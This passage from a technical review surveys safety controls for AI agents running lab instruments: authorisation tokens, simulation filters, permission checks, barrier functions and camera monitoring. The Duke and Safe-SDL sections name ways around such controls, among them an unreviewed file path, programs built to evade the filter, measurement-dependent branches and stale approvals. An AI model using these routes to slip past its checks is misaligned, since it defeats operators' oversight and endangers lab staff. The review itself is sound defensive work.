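Some rules also need information that the software does not have. LabGuard's examples include 60 about ventilation, but the laboratory state Yang and colleagues describe covers only the containers and the robot. A check cannot confirm that a fume hood is running unless someone connects the hood to the system. Many hazard statements from PubChem concern exposure, ventilation and protective equipment, but the paper lists the main checks compiled from PubChem's statements as limits on motion, heat and the order of steps. These limits may reduce the risk, but they do not enforce what the statements require.

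LabGuard rejects any form it cannot turn into a working check. This is better than running a faulty check, but the hazard behind the rejected rule remains. If nobody reads the list of rejections, people may assume the robot follows every rule in the manual.

### Choosing who writes the rules

The replay test is the most direct comparison for laboratories because LabGuard compiled both sets of forms with the same software. The labels from people caught more hazards and raised fewer false alarms.

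Wang and colleagues found a similar gap outside the laboratory. Their hand-written rules stopped every hazardous task in ten categories of household accident, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model had a precision of 0.96 but a recall of 0.71. Rules from earlier research prevented traffic violations in all eight driving scenarios, while o1's rules prevented them in five. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they wrote the household rules from the test set's own descriptions of the risks. o1 is also an old model now.

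In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model extract rules from the written customer service policies of an airline and a shop. Of the candidate rules, 37% for the airline and 13% for the shop had structural defects. For example, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before any action into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. A laboratory could have the same problem if "check that the door is open before any action" applied to every command, because the rule would block the command that opens the door.

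Simple code can find many such defects by comparing each rule with the list of available commands. After this check, the model's rules were not significantly worse than 16 hand-written ones, although the tests were too small to show that the two sets were equally good. Yu and colleagues also replayed rules against records of past work. One rule, from a separate development set, would have refused 95.9% of the calls in tasks the agent had completed correctly. A laboratory with logs of successful experiments could test new rules this way before using them on a robot.

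An automatic check needs correct inputs as well as correct rules. In *VeriGuard* (2025), software verifies the checking code before use, but a language model fills in the values that the code examines at run time. If the model fills in the wrong substance, the code will run correctly but give the wrong result.

The best division of work is probably for a model to draft the forms and a chemist to approve them. Reviewing LabGuard's 203 rules at two minutes each would take just under seven hours, about as long as setting up RABIT for one workstation. In the replay test, a perfect review would have recovered the 13 scenarios lost to the model's mistakes. It would not have recovered the 16 that needed new kinds of check. For those, a chemist would have to work out what to measure and a programmer would have to write the function.

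## Limiting which commands can reach the equipment

A safety rule protects the equipment only if every command has to pass it. An agent can get around the rule if it can log in to the robot's computer directly, or change a program after someone has approved it. Research groups at Duke University and the University of Toronto have therefore put fixed software between the agent and the instruments, and closed most other routes. The software checks facts, such as whether someone has authorised the exact command, whether its values are within set limits, and whether the instrument is free, rather than asking a language model whether the command seems safe.

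### Tokens that cover one command

The Duke group works with trapped ions, which are individual charged atoms held in a vacuum by electric fields and cooled and measured with lasers. The lasers and fields need constant recalibration, which researchers still do mostly by hand. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes giving this work to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent writes new control programs instead of choosing from ready-made routines, so nobody can list its possible commands in advance.

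The agent sends all programs and other requests to a safety filter, which is the only part of the control system it can contact. The filter forwards a request only after issuing an *authorisation token*, a digital permit for one request with specific contents. The filter cancels the token when the request runs, so the agent cannot reuse it, attach it to a different request or use it for two requests at once.

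Tying the token to the contents prevents an approval from carrying over to a changed program. When three users shared AutoDNA, for example, its agents rewrote one program to use a thermal cycler instead of a heater. A general approval of "the incubation program" would still have covered the new version, but with a token for the original contents, a filter like Duke's would have had to check the rewritten program from the beginning.

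The filter issues most tokens itself after running the program in a simulation. A person has to issue the token for sensitive operations, such as turning off the trap's radio-frequency field, which releases all the ions and forces someone to reload the trap. A token issued by a person can allow a set number of repeats, and operators can revoke it at any time.

### Comparing a simulated run with device limits

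The automatic review of a program has four steps:

1. Software scans the program's text for forbidden operations, such as commands that act on the computer instead of the experiment.
2. A simulator runs the program on a separate computer, with software models in place of the real devices. It records every operation that the program would perform.
3. The filter compares each operation with the limits that operators have set for that device. These cover voltages, digital pulses, and the frequency and strength of signals.
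4. If any value is outside its limits, the filter blocks the program. Otherwise it issues a token.

Simulating a program reveals values that don't appear in its text. Suppose an output must stay at or below 5 volts. A program sets it to 1 volt and then adds 0.5 volts in each of ten rounds of a loop. No voltage written in the program is larger than 1, but the simulated output reaches 5.5 volts in the ninth round.

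As in LabGuard, the filter does not use a language model to reach its verdict. It approved all 631 programs in a set of realistic calibration scripts, which suggests a false alarm rate below about 0.5% for such programs. In adversarial tests, it enforced the configured limits on the actions it was designed to check, but some programs written to evade it got through.

The filter saves time by storing a fingerprint of each approved program, a short code computed from the program's text, so that an identical program can get a new token without another simulation. This is risky when operators tighten a limit. If they lower the maximum from 5 volts to 4, a 4.5-volt program they approved earlier can still run until someone deletes the stored approval. Wang and colleagues leave that deletion to the operators because simulating every stored program again after each change would be too slow during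 routine tuning. Including the limits in the fingerprint would remove the risk, but each program would then need a new simulation whenever the limits changed.

The limits can also be incomplete. Two channels can each stay within their own limits and still put too much total power into one laser beam, unless the operators have added a combined limit. The filter checks only the outputs that a program sets, so it does not recheck a value left over from an earlier program. The simulator does not reproduce every feature of every device, so the real hardware may behave differently from the simulated record.

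Even with perfect limits, the filter protects only the hardware. A program can stay within every limit and still run a meaningless experiment. The Duke team expects the agent to detect such errors in its results.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how the filter handles unlisted devices. The design description says the filter blocks the program and refers it to a person, who can add the device with suitable limits or issue a token for that one request. But a later summary of the filter's boundaries says any undeclared channel passes because it is outside the filter's scope. The difference matters most for equipment that someone installed but forgot to register. The source code is public, so a laboratory can test how the filter behaves with a harmless unlisted device.

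### Hardware the agent cannot reach

The Duke team keeps the agent from operating the most hazardous equipment. The simulated record includes the controls for a valve that lets oxygen into the vacuum chamber, but the filter's settings forbid their use, so any program that uses the valve fails the review. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap runs on a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it.

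This is stronger than the restriction on AILA, the microscope agent whose developers only withheld the documentation for critical operations. Even if an agent at Duke guessed the right command for the oven, it would have no way to send it.

Withholding hardware from an agent works only if the agent has no other way to reach it. At Duke, the agent's network connection leads only to the filter, and the team disabled the functions that could turn that connection into general access to the computer. The filter also runs under an account with few privileges. One way around the filter remains, because the control system can run an agent-written file before the filter has reviewed it. The researchers left this gap open to keep the agent efficient and plan to close it later.

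The simulator has no model of some instruments that are useful to the agent, such as a generator that drives a magnetic coil to cancel interference from the building's power lines. The filter cannot automatically review commands to these instruments, so the commands need a token from a person. With this arrangement and repeated advice from an operator, the agent made the ion's quantum state last about eight times longer, from roughly 0.18 to 1.5 milliseconds.

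Under these restrictions, the agent could still do useful work with little supervision. It built a five-stage calibration procedure from short instructions and needed an operator's advice in only one stage. The team also ran the filter on a second ion-trap system, at the University of Maryland. That test used the real control hardware but no ions, so it shows that the software is portable but provides little evidence of how the agent would perform there.

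### Why simulation cannot cover every measurement

A simulator cannot predict the result of a real measurement. The Duke system detects an ion's state by shining a laser on it and counting the photons that come back. A bright ion returns many photons and a dark one almost none, but the simulator always returns a count of zero.

Suppose a program measures the ion and then sets an output to 3 volts if the ion is dark or 9 volts if it is bright. The program is unsafe if the limit is 5 volts. But the ion is always dark in the simulation, so the 9-volt command never appears in the record.

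The filter could in theory simulate both outcomes, but a program with ten such measurements would have 1,024 possible paths, and one with twenty would have more than a million. If the program repeats a step until the ion turns bright, the number of paths has no fixed limit, and the program may never end. The filter's guarantee therefore covers only programs whose operations don't depend on measurements made during the run. Its text scan rejects programs that obviously break this rule, but it can miss less obvious ones.

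The agent can still react to results between programs by reading the data from one and writing the next, which then gets its own review. This process is enough for the calibrations at Duke, because each follows a sequence that is fully specified before the first measurement. It is too slow for experiments that must respond to an ion within a fraction of a second.

Many chemical procedures depend on measurements in the same way. An instruction to add base until the solution reaches pH 7 does not specify how much base the pump will deliver. A simulation can estimate the volume, but the estimate will be wrong if the solution is more acidic than labeled. A limit on the total volume would help if the pump's own software enforced it during the run, regardless of the pH reading.

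### An agent that chooses from approved actions

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, the Toronto group (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent control of a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the substances in a sample and measures their masses. The agent reacts to every measurement but can only choose from a short list of actions that people have approved.

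The aim was to find the best way to turn the compound p-toluidine into an orange dye. The agent proposed a set of reactions, chemists reviewed it, and people prepared 28 small samples on a plate. Twenty-four tested six oxidants at four doses each, and the other four were controls. The agent then decided which sample to measure next, interpreted the data and chose which measurements to repeat.

Before the measurements began, the agent drafted a set of limits and a researcher approved them. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch that let the agent operate the instrument. After that, the agent could take individual measurements without approval, but software checked each request in several places.

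| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which samples, method and injection volume the agent may use, and how many injections | The researcher |
| Which sample to measure next, and what the result means | The agent |
| Whether a request fits the approved limits | The software that runs the agent's tools |
| Whether the sample exists and the user has access to it | The laboratory's database service |
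| Whether the method is on the approved list and the instrument is available | A service on the instrument's computer |

The last check does not depend on the others. If a fault in the agent's software let an unapproved method through, the service on the instrument's computer could still reject it.

In the main test, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or postponed 12 of them. Six were repeated requests or attempts to measure a sample that was already in the queue. In three cases the instrument was in use or its queue was full, and in two the agent tried to create a set of measurements that already existed. The remaining call came before the researcher had turned on the switch. Each refusal included a reason, so the agent could respond sensibly. For example, when the switch was off, it posted the request for the researcher to review.

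Eleven of the 12 refusals prevented conflicts or wasted work, and the other stopped an injection that the researcher had not yet authorised. None involved an unapproved method or too many injections, because the agent never tried either. The test shows that the checks can manage a cooperative agent on a busy instrument, but it gives little evidence of how they would handle a dangerous command. The checks do not cover chemical hazards, so Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate agent to assess these before a researcher approves the limits.

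The injection limit also had two gaps. About 20 minutes after approving a maximum of 20 injections, the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample and raised the maximum to 30. The interface had no function for changing an approved limit, so the new number went directly into the database without a new approval. The agent used exactly 20 in the end, so the old limit would have been enough. The limit also covered only one series of measurements, so it did not count 12 other injections, including 11 that the agent had submitted before the approval.

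Within these limits, the agent worked for up to eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. It correctly identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant, and its ranking matched an analysis done with the manufacturer's software.

Because the agent measured every sample, this run does not show how well it chooses when measurements are limited. Liu and colleagues tested that in 23 simulated runs, using stored data for each sample the agent picked. The agent found the best sample in all 14 runs that allowed at least eight injections, usually at about the seventh. Picking samples at random would take 14.5 injections on average. But when the agent could measure all 28 samples, it went through the plate in order and reached the best one at the 21st injection. This was a single run on one plate, so it may not be typical, but it suggests that a limit on an agent's actions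 can also change its strategy.

### Permissions in the Model Hardware Standard

Duke and Toronto each built their checks for their own equipment. In August 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced the Model Hardware Standard, a common format for connecting agents to instruments. Each instrument gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions for the device.

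The driver also produces a reference file for the agent that lists what the instrument can measure, what the agent can adjust, and which safety limits apply. Users supply this information in ordinary language, by writing it themselves or by answering an agent's questions. This makes it easy to record facts that usually exist only in a manual or in someone's memory, such as the weight of a robot arm. A wrong answer could produce a wrong safety limit, so someone should check the finished file against the manual.

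The announcement does not describe a system of permissions that would let a laboratory allow an agent to read a temperature but not set it, or require a person's approval for a particular command. *Model Hardware Standard*, an article by the technology company noze, notes that neither the specification nor a written security model was public on 29 August. Anthropic planned to develop more safety evaluations with its partners before releasing the standard as open source.

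The most relevant early test took place at Carnegie Mellon University, where an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras. According to noze, researchers created six faults:

- a missing plate
- a rotated plate
- a busy plate reader
- a disconnected camera
- a device that did not respond
- an active emergency stop

The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is a good sign, but six cases are few, and all of them concerned whether the equipment was ready. None tested a command with a dangerous value or one the agent had no permission to give.

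A laboratory could add permissions by placing a filter like Duke's in front of the drivers. Agents can reach the drivers through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to tools, and the Duke filter already works with it. But agents can also reach them through typed commands and program files, which a filter on the protocol would not cover, so the laboratory would have to close or check those routes too.

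Limits and permissions would not prevent every unhelpful action. When bubbles caused an error in a test at the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude tried again in the same well, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. A single retry would not exceed a pipette's limits, but a cap on repeated commands, like the one in Toronto, could have stopped the retries.

### Checking against the current state of the laboratory

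Whether a command is safe depends on the current state of the laboratory, so VERID, Google's digital twin for laboratory robots, keeps its record of that state between programs. It first runs each block of commands on a copy of the current record, and the robot receives the commands only if this trial succeeds. Signals from the equipment update the record during the real run.

A lasting record also makes it easier to recover from faults. When a communication failure interrupted a run on the last of four dyes, VERID still had a record of the finished steps, so the agent continued from that point instead of starting again. Delley and colleagues have tested the system only with dyes and water, where a mistake has minor consequences.

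*Safe-SDL*, the proposal for safety controls that introduced the syntax-to-safety gap, extends this idea into a full procedure for every operation. *Safe-SDL* borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. When a bank transfers money, its database must either complete both halves of the transfer or cancel both. The laboratory version has six steps:

1. **Create.** The AI planner submits the change it wants, and the software records the request along with the planner's reasons.
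2. **Read.** The software reserves the equipment and materials so that nothing else can use them, and reads the current state from the sensors.
3. **Undergo.** A digital twin simulates the operation from start to finish.
4. **Test.** The software compares the simulated path with the safety limits, allowing for uncertainty in the model.
5. **Do.** The equipment carries out the operation. The software stops it if the sensor readings differ too much from the simulation.
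6. **Confirm.** The software checks that the laboratory has reached the intended state, then releases the equipment.

The reservation in the second step prevents a fault that separate simulations would miss. Suppose a bottle contains 60 mL of solvent and two agents each plan to take 50 mL. Each plan works in its own simulation, but the second agent to reach the bottle will find only 10 mL. The reservation makes that agent wait, so its simulation starts with the correct volume.

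If a step fails, the software cancels the operation, logs it and restores the earlier state where possible. A robot cannot take acid back out of a mixture the way a database can reverse a half-finished transfer. For many operations, the laboratory will therefore need a plan for reaching a safe state partway through the procedure, such as cooling the flask and continuing to stir.

Detailed simulations can also take too long to run before every command. *Safe-SDL* recommends using simple models, which can answer in under a second, for routine operations and detailed physical models for new materials or extreme conditions. It also recommends comparing predictions with results after each run. If the gap between them keeps growing, either the model is poor or a sensor is failing, and the laboratory may need to restrict its operations until someone finds the cause.

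*Safe-SDL* presents a framework, not a tested product. To support it, the paper cites other groups' tests of language models and describes existing systems that use similar ideas. It proposes useful measures, such as the share of safe operations that a system wrongly blocks, but reports no trial that measures them for the transactions.

### Correcting commands during a run

The framework's other main tool, the *control barrier function*, works while the equipment is running. It changes a command only as much as needed to keep the laboratory within its limits.

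The method starts with a function *h* that measures how far the laboratory is from a limit. It is positive on the safe side, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The software also needs a model of how fast *h* changes for any command *u*. It then enforces this rule:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The rule allows *h* to fall quickly when it is large, far from the limit, but only slowly near the limit and not at all at the limit. The constant γ sets how fast the laboratory may approach the limit. If the agent's command obeys the rule, the software passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the software finds the command closest to the agent's that does.

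A heater makes a simple example. Suppose that a flask at temperature *T* (in °C) stands in a room at 25 °C, and the heater's power is *u* watts. The model is:

d*T*/d*t* = −0.01(*T* − 25) + 0.05*u*

The first term is the cooling from heat lost to the room, and the second is the warming from the heater, both in °C per second. If the limit is 80 °C, then *h* = 80 − *T*. With γ = 0.02, the rule becomes:

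d*T*/d*t* ≤ 0.02(80 − *T*)

Now suppose that the flask is at 75 °C and the agent requests 20 W.

- Cooling: 0.01 × (75 − 25) = 0.5 °C per second
- Warming at 20 W: 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 °C per second
- Net change: 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 °C per second
- Fastest rise allowed: 0.02 × (80 − 75) = 0.1 °C per second
- Highest power allowed: (0.1 + 0.5) ÷ 0.05 = 12 W

The software cuts the request from 20 W to 12 W. A request for 10 W would pass unchanged. Without the rule, a steady 20 W would eventually heat the flask to 125 °C.

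The software has to repeat this calculation frequently because the highest power allowed, 27 − 0.2*T* watts, depends on the temperature. At 80 °C it is 11 W, exactly enough to replace the heat lost to the room, so the flask approaches 80 °C without crossing it. If the software froze and left the heater at 12 W, the flask would pass 80 °C after about 69 seconds and continue towards 85 °C.

The rule also relies on the model being right. Suppose that a reaction starts in the flask and adds 0.3 °C per second, and that the model does not include it. The software still allows 27 − 0.2*T* watts. If the agent keeps requesting at least that much, the true change in temperature is:

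d*T*/d*t* = 0.02(80 − *T*) + 0.3

This reaches zero at 95 °C, where the temperature settles, 15 °C above the limit. The software still allows 8 W of heating there, because its mathematical guarantee holds only while its model is accurate. The model predicts that the flask should be cooling by 0.3 °C per second, but heat from the reaction exactly offsets that cooling.

The barrier function still helps in this case because it reduces the power as the temperature rises. A heater fixed at 11 W would also be safe according to the model, but with the reaction it would heat the flask to 110 °C.

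A laboratory can allow for unknown heat by building a margin into the rule. If the software always assumes an extra 0.3 °C per second, the highest power allowed becomes 21 − 0.2*T* watts, and the flask stays at or below 80 °C even with the reaction. But without the reaction, the agent could never heat the flask above 65 °C. A chemist who needed 75 °C would have to reduce the margin, and would need good evidence about the reaction to do so safely.

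An interlock can provide protection without the model. A separate temperature switch could cut the heater's power at 85 °C, whatever the software calculates. At that temperature the flask loses 0.6 °C per second to the room, so it would cool despite the reaction. But if the reaction instead added 0.7 °C per second, the flask would keep warming with the heater off. *Safe-SDL* notes that barrier functions require commands with enough influence over the quantity at risk, and a heater cannot cool the flask. The laboratory would need a cooling system, or a way to stop adding reagent before too much built up in the flask.

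## Watching the experiment with cameras and sensors

A command can pass every check and still fail in the laboratory, because a pipette tip can fall off or a robot arm can drop a vial. *Labference* (2026), a set of tests for laboratory robots, includes a task in which the robot must reach a target weight by placing standard weights on a balance. A system controlled by a GPT model chose the right weight in all ten trials but completed only eight of them. Robots with a different kind of controller sometimes moved a weight successfully but chose the wrong one.

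A physical failure can also put the rest of the plan out of date. Suppose the target is 200 g and the balance reads 150 g, so the robot tries to add 50 g. If the weight misses the pan, the balance still reads 150 g, but software that tracks only its own commands will record 200 g and move on. A runtime monitor can detect the failure by comparing a measurement with the predicted value. The monitor needs a sensor that responds to that step, a prediction, and a rule for how large a difference to accept.

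Many laboratory robots have no sensor to detect whether liquid has entered or left the pipette tip. One is the Opentrons OT-2, the pipetting robot for which Setty and colleagues built AEGIS. If the robot makes all the right movements but transfers nothing, its log looks the same as after a successful transfer. The resulting bad measurement then enters the data and can influence the choice of the next experiment.

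### Four images of every transfer

For the camera layer of AEGIS, Setty and colleagues put an ordinary webcam in front of the robot and a sheet of black cardboard behind it, and recorded one image per second. The software then does four things for each well:

1. It gets the time of each command from the robot and picks four matching images, which show the tip as it draws up liquid, carries it, dispenses it and lifts away.
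2. A small image-recognition model finds the tip in each image and crops the picture around it. The team trained this model in about two minutes on 69 images that they had labeled by hand.
3. The software shrinks each crop to 48 × 48 grey pixels and joins the four together, which gives 4 × 48 × 48 = 9,216 numbers.
4. A statistical model of normal transfers tries to reproduce these numbers. The worse the match, the more unusual the transfer.

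The statistical model uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the main patterns of variation in a set of examples. In 26 normal transfers, 15 patterns accounted for 97.7% of the variation. For a new transfer, the software looks for the combination of these patterns that comes closest to the real images. The anomaly score is the *reconstruction error*, the sum of the squared differences over all the pixels:

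error = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²

Here *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* and *x̂*ᵢ is the model's reconstruction of it.

As a simplified example, suppose the model receives two numbers instead of 9,216, the heights of the liquid in the tip before and after dispensing. In normal transfers, the first height varies with the volume, but the second is always zero. If a tip holds 20 mm of liquid before dispensing and 5 mm afterwards, the closest reconstruction is 20 mm and 0 mm, so the squared error is 5² = 25.

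The model learns only from normal transfers, so nobody has to collect examples of every possible fault. With only 26 transfers to train on, a simple method worked better than more powerful ones. A neural network trained on the same transfers learned to copy whatever it received, so it reproduced faulty transfers as accurately as normal ones.

### The test on recorded transfers

Setty and colleagues first tested the anomaly score on recordings, without the vision-language model that makes the final decision in live runs. They planted 36 faults, using red dye, yellow dye and water. To imitate a new plate, they fitted the scoring model on every plate except the one they were testing, then set the alarm threshold from one normal well on that plate. The score detected 23 of the 36 faults.

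| Planted fault | Caught |
|---|---|
| Three quarters of the liquid stays in the tip | 3 of 3 |
| Half stays in the tip | 2 of 3 |
| One quarter stays in the tip | 1 of 3 |
| Other partial dispenses | 11 of 15 |
| Nothing dispensed | 5 of 6 |
| Air bubble | 1 of 6 |

The score also flagged 6 of the 10 normal wells held back for the test. That 60% rate is close to the 64% it flagged among faulty wells, so the score was hardly better than guessing. The F1 of 0.71 is misleading because most of the wells were faulty, and flagging all 46 would have scored 0.88.

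The anomaly score separates faulty from normal transfers better than these alarms do. A randomly chosen faulty transfer scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one about 80% of the time. Much of the problem therefore lies in the threshold, which depended on a single well. A fixed threshold would not solve this, because the typical score of a normal transfer doubled between two sessions, from 0.014 to 0.028. Lighting and camera settings can both shift the score.

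Small volumes were harder still. With a pipette for up to 20 microlitres, the score caught only 31% of the faults. The tip took up too few pixels, and adding more training examples did not help.

### Letting a vision-language model decide

The anomaly score is too unreliable to stop the robot directly. In a live run, it only selects wells for a vision-language model to examine, and only that model can trigger a pause. Setty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since superseded.

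At the start of each run, the software scores the first six wells and assumes they are normal. It calculates the median of their scores and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from that median. Later wells pass without further checks if their scores lie within 0.7 MAD of the median.

Suppose the first six scores are 0.012, 0.013, 0.014, 0.014, 0.015 and 0.018. The median is 0.014 and the MAD is 0.001, so wells with scores between 0.0133 and 0.0147 pass. The software sends any other well to the vision-language model, including wells where it could not find a tip.

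The model receives the four cropped images and the colour of the liquid. It has to assess them three times in one answer, as a sceptic, as a routine checker and as an expert, and the robot pauses if any of the three assessments is a fail. (The pause took effect about 13 seconds after the fault, a delay that the next section covers.)

The team compared this default mode with one that sends the model every well after the first six. They ran each combination five times on a real robot, with one planted fault per run.

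| Planted fault | Liquid | Caught in default mode | Caught when every well goes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dispense | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Partial dispense | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Nothing drawn up | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Missing tip | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

Five runs give only a rough estimate of the true rate. A result of 3 in 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

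Sending every well to the model helped detect partial dispensing because leftover dye is easy to recognise. The last image shows a coloured column in a tip that should be empty. The model reported this in all ten runs with dye, so the misses in default mode probably happened because the anomaly score did not flag those wells.

Water is nearly invisible in a transparent tip, so a tip with water left in it looks much like an empty one. A sharper camera would help only a little because the scene itself lacks contrast. The model rated its own confidence as low or medium in every water run, and the test's only false pause occurred on a normal well of water.

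Setty and colleagues point out that in the recorded test the anomaly score caught 8 of 12 faults with water, as many as with red dye. They conclude that the score responds to the liquid's shape instead of its colour, and attribute the misses in the live test to the narrow pass range and the vision-language model. But the score also flagged 6 of 10 normal wells, so it would catch many faulty ones by chance, and the 8 catches are weak evidence that it can detect water.

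A more promising solution is to photograph the plate from above and check how much liquid arrived in each well. The robot's moving part blocks this view for most of the run, so the camera can only take the photograph at the end. An early version of this check detected a partial dispense of water after the run. By then it is too late to save the sample, but the bad reading can still be kept out of the data.

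When the pipette drew up nothing, sending every well to the model seemed to make results worse. The team thinks this happened because the model relied too much on the last image, taken after dispensing, when a tip that never filled looks the same as one that emptied normally. The image of the tip in transit shows the difference, and the anomaly score uses all four images.

This explains why the model misses some of these faults, but not why it would miss more when it examines every well. The default mode also needs the model's agreement before it can pause the robot. Unless the model received different information in the two modes, the drop from three faults caught to two is probably due to chance.

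### What the camera check costs

Each well sent to the model costs about $0.108. Setty and colleagues estimate that checking a 96-well plate costs $10.33 if the model examines every well and $1.63 in default mode, where they estimate that 15.7% of wells need the model.

That share looks low for such a narrow pass range. The MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median, so normally no more than half of the first six scores can lie within 0.7 MAD of the median, and in the example above only two do. If later wells vary as much as the first six, at least half the plate will go to the model, costing about $5 or more. A laboratory planning to use the default mode should count how many wells go to the model in a few normal runs.

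### Pressure sensors and balances

Some industrial pipetting machines avoid the problem with water by measuring the air pressure inside the pipette. The pressure falls when the piston pulls back to draw up liquid. It barely changes if the tip is in air, and it falls further and stays low if the tip is blocked.

Setty and colleagues describe two commercial systems. Hamilton's machines record the pressure throughout each transfer and compare the curve with the range expected for that type of liquid. Tecan's machines use pressure and electrical capacitance to find the surface of the liquid, and also monitor the pipetting itself. The machines cost between $100,000 and $300,000 and use proprietary software, which makes them hard to combine with other robots. The AEGIS camera layer needs only a webcam and a laptop besides the robot.

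Pressure sensors also miss some errors. A normal pressure curve shows that the tip took in roughly the right kind of liquid, but that liquid may still be the wrong clear solution. The curve also doesn't show which well received the liquid. The laboratory needs suitable reference curves, and an unusual solvent may not match any existing curve. Setty and colleagues did not test their camera against a pressure system, so their results don't show how many more faults the expensive machines would catch.

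A balance under the plate could provide another check. One hundred microlitres of water weighs about 100 mg, so if a quarter of it stays in the tip, the plate will be about 25 mg too light. This works for transparent liquids, but a balance cannot show which well received the liquid. It is also less useful for very small volumes, because evaporation and vibration can hide the difference.

### Monitoring the room with Chemist Eye

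Other sensors monitor the people and robots around the experiment. *Chemist Eye* (April 2026) describes such a system, which a University of Liverpool team built for a laboratory with three mobile robots. Some of its stations have loudspeakers, along with colour and depth cameras that locate people in the room. Others have infrared cameras that measure the temperature at chosen places, such as a hotplate. The system uses a vision-language model to answer questions about the images.

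The system responds to three kinds of danger:

- If a worker has no lab coat, it stops the robots and plays a spoken reminder. If the worker still has no coat after ten minutes, it sends a message to staff.
- If someone is on the floor, it alerts staff and tries to move the robots out of the way so that help can get through.
- If a monitored spot gets too hot, it alerts staff and tries to move the robots away.

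If several dangers occur at once, the system prioritizes fire, then a possible medical emergency, then a missing lab coat. To protect privacy, it does not store camera images, and its messages show workers as markers on a map.

Fire detection only compares a temperature with a limit, so it needs no AI. The team set the limit at 55 °C for the tests so that a hotplate could trigger it safely. The infrared reading arrives in about 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire can spread within seconds, possibly before the robots can get away.

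The Liverpool team tested the system by replaying recordings from the laboratory and simulating the emergencies. The abstract reports success rates of 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for decisions about the robots.

The wording of the question greatly affected hazard spotting. In a first test with fairly simple images, the small model LLaVA-Phi3 was right 74% of the time when asked whether the person was wearing a lab coat. Its accuracy rose to 97.5% when the software asked three questions and searched the answers for words such as "white" and "coat". The team chose these words by studying the models' answers, so accuracy may be lower on new images.

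A second test used 900 harder images, some with several people or bodies partly out of view. It included YOLOv8-pose, a conventional vision model that locates body joints.

| Task | Model | Correct when there was a problem | Correct when there was none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor | LLaVA-7B | 98% | 75% |
| Person on the floor | LLaVA-Phi3 | 97% | 83% |
| Person on the floor | YOLOv8-pose | 63% | 98% |
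| Missing lab coat | LLaVA-7B | 86% | 91% |
| Missing lab coat | LLaVA-Phi3 | 77% | 89% |

*Chemist Eye* does not explain how the team arrived at 88%, but the overall accuracies of the two language-based models in this test ranged from 83% to 90%. Overall accuracy combines missed emergencies with false alarms. LLaVA-Phi3 missed few people on the floor, but it wrongly reported about one in six of those who were fine. In a busy laboratory this could produce frequent false alarms, unless the system required the same result from several images. That would delay alarms, because the model needed about 12 seconds per image, compared with 0.009 seconds for YOLOv8-pose.

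The 95% figure is for choosing where to send the robots after an accident or a fire. The vision-language model received a map of the laboratory and had to pick a position for each of the three robots. A choice failed if the position did not exist, the robots blocked each other, or one of them ended up too close to the danger.

With only the map, the two LLaVA models succeeded in 2 to 6 of 10 trials, depending on the type of map and emergency. Giving them a list of all valid positions did not reliably help, and their success rate in fires was just 1 to 4 in 10. The best results came when software first removed every position too close to a person or hazard and gave the model only the remaining ones. LLaVA-7B then succeeded in 19 of 20 accident trials, and GPT-4o mini had the same success rate in both accidents and fires.

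The 95% therefore measures how well a model chooses from positions that fixed code has already marked as safe. Even with this help, LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only 8 of 20 accident trials. The Liverpool researchers conclude that the models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own, and they suggest fixed parking areas for the robots to simplify the decision. All three models are now old, and newer ones may read the map better, but there is little reason to use a language model for a choice that a short program can make.

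### Finding hazards that nobody asked about

Chemist Eye checks for a few known dangers. A more general monitor would have to find whatever is wrong on a laboratory bench. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on artificial images, because real hazards are too dangerous to stage.

The images are based on written laboratory scenarios. GPT-5 turned each scenario into a scene graph, a structured list of objects, their condition and how they relate, such as an open bottle next to a flame. An image generator then drew the scene. The final set contains 1,207 images of 362 scenarios, and 37% of the images show a hazard.

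Seven vision-language models then had to decide whether each scene was hazardous. In one version of the test, they received only the image. In another, they had to write their own scene graph from the image before answering. In a third, they received the correct scene graph as text, without the image. The table shows their F1 scores.

| Model | Image only | Image, with the model's own scene graph | Correct scene graph only |
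|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

For comparison, a monitor that called every scene hazardous would have an F1 of 0.54. (Llama's 0.71 means little, because 97% of its answers in that version were not in a usable format.)

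All seven models did better with the text than with the image. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the models can identify which situations are dangerous but have trouble working out what is in the scene from the image. Writing a scene graph first helped the weaker models but not the two Gemini models.

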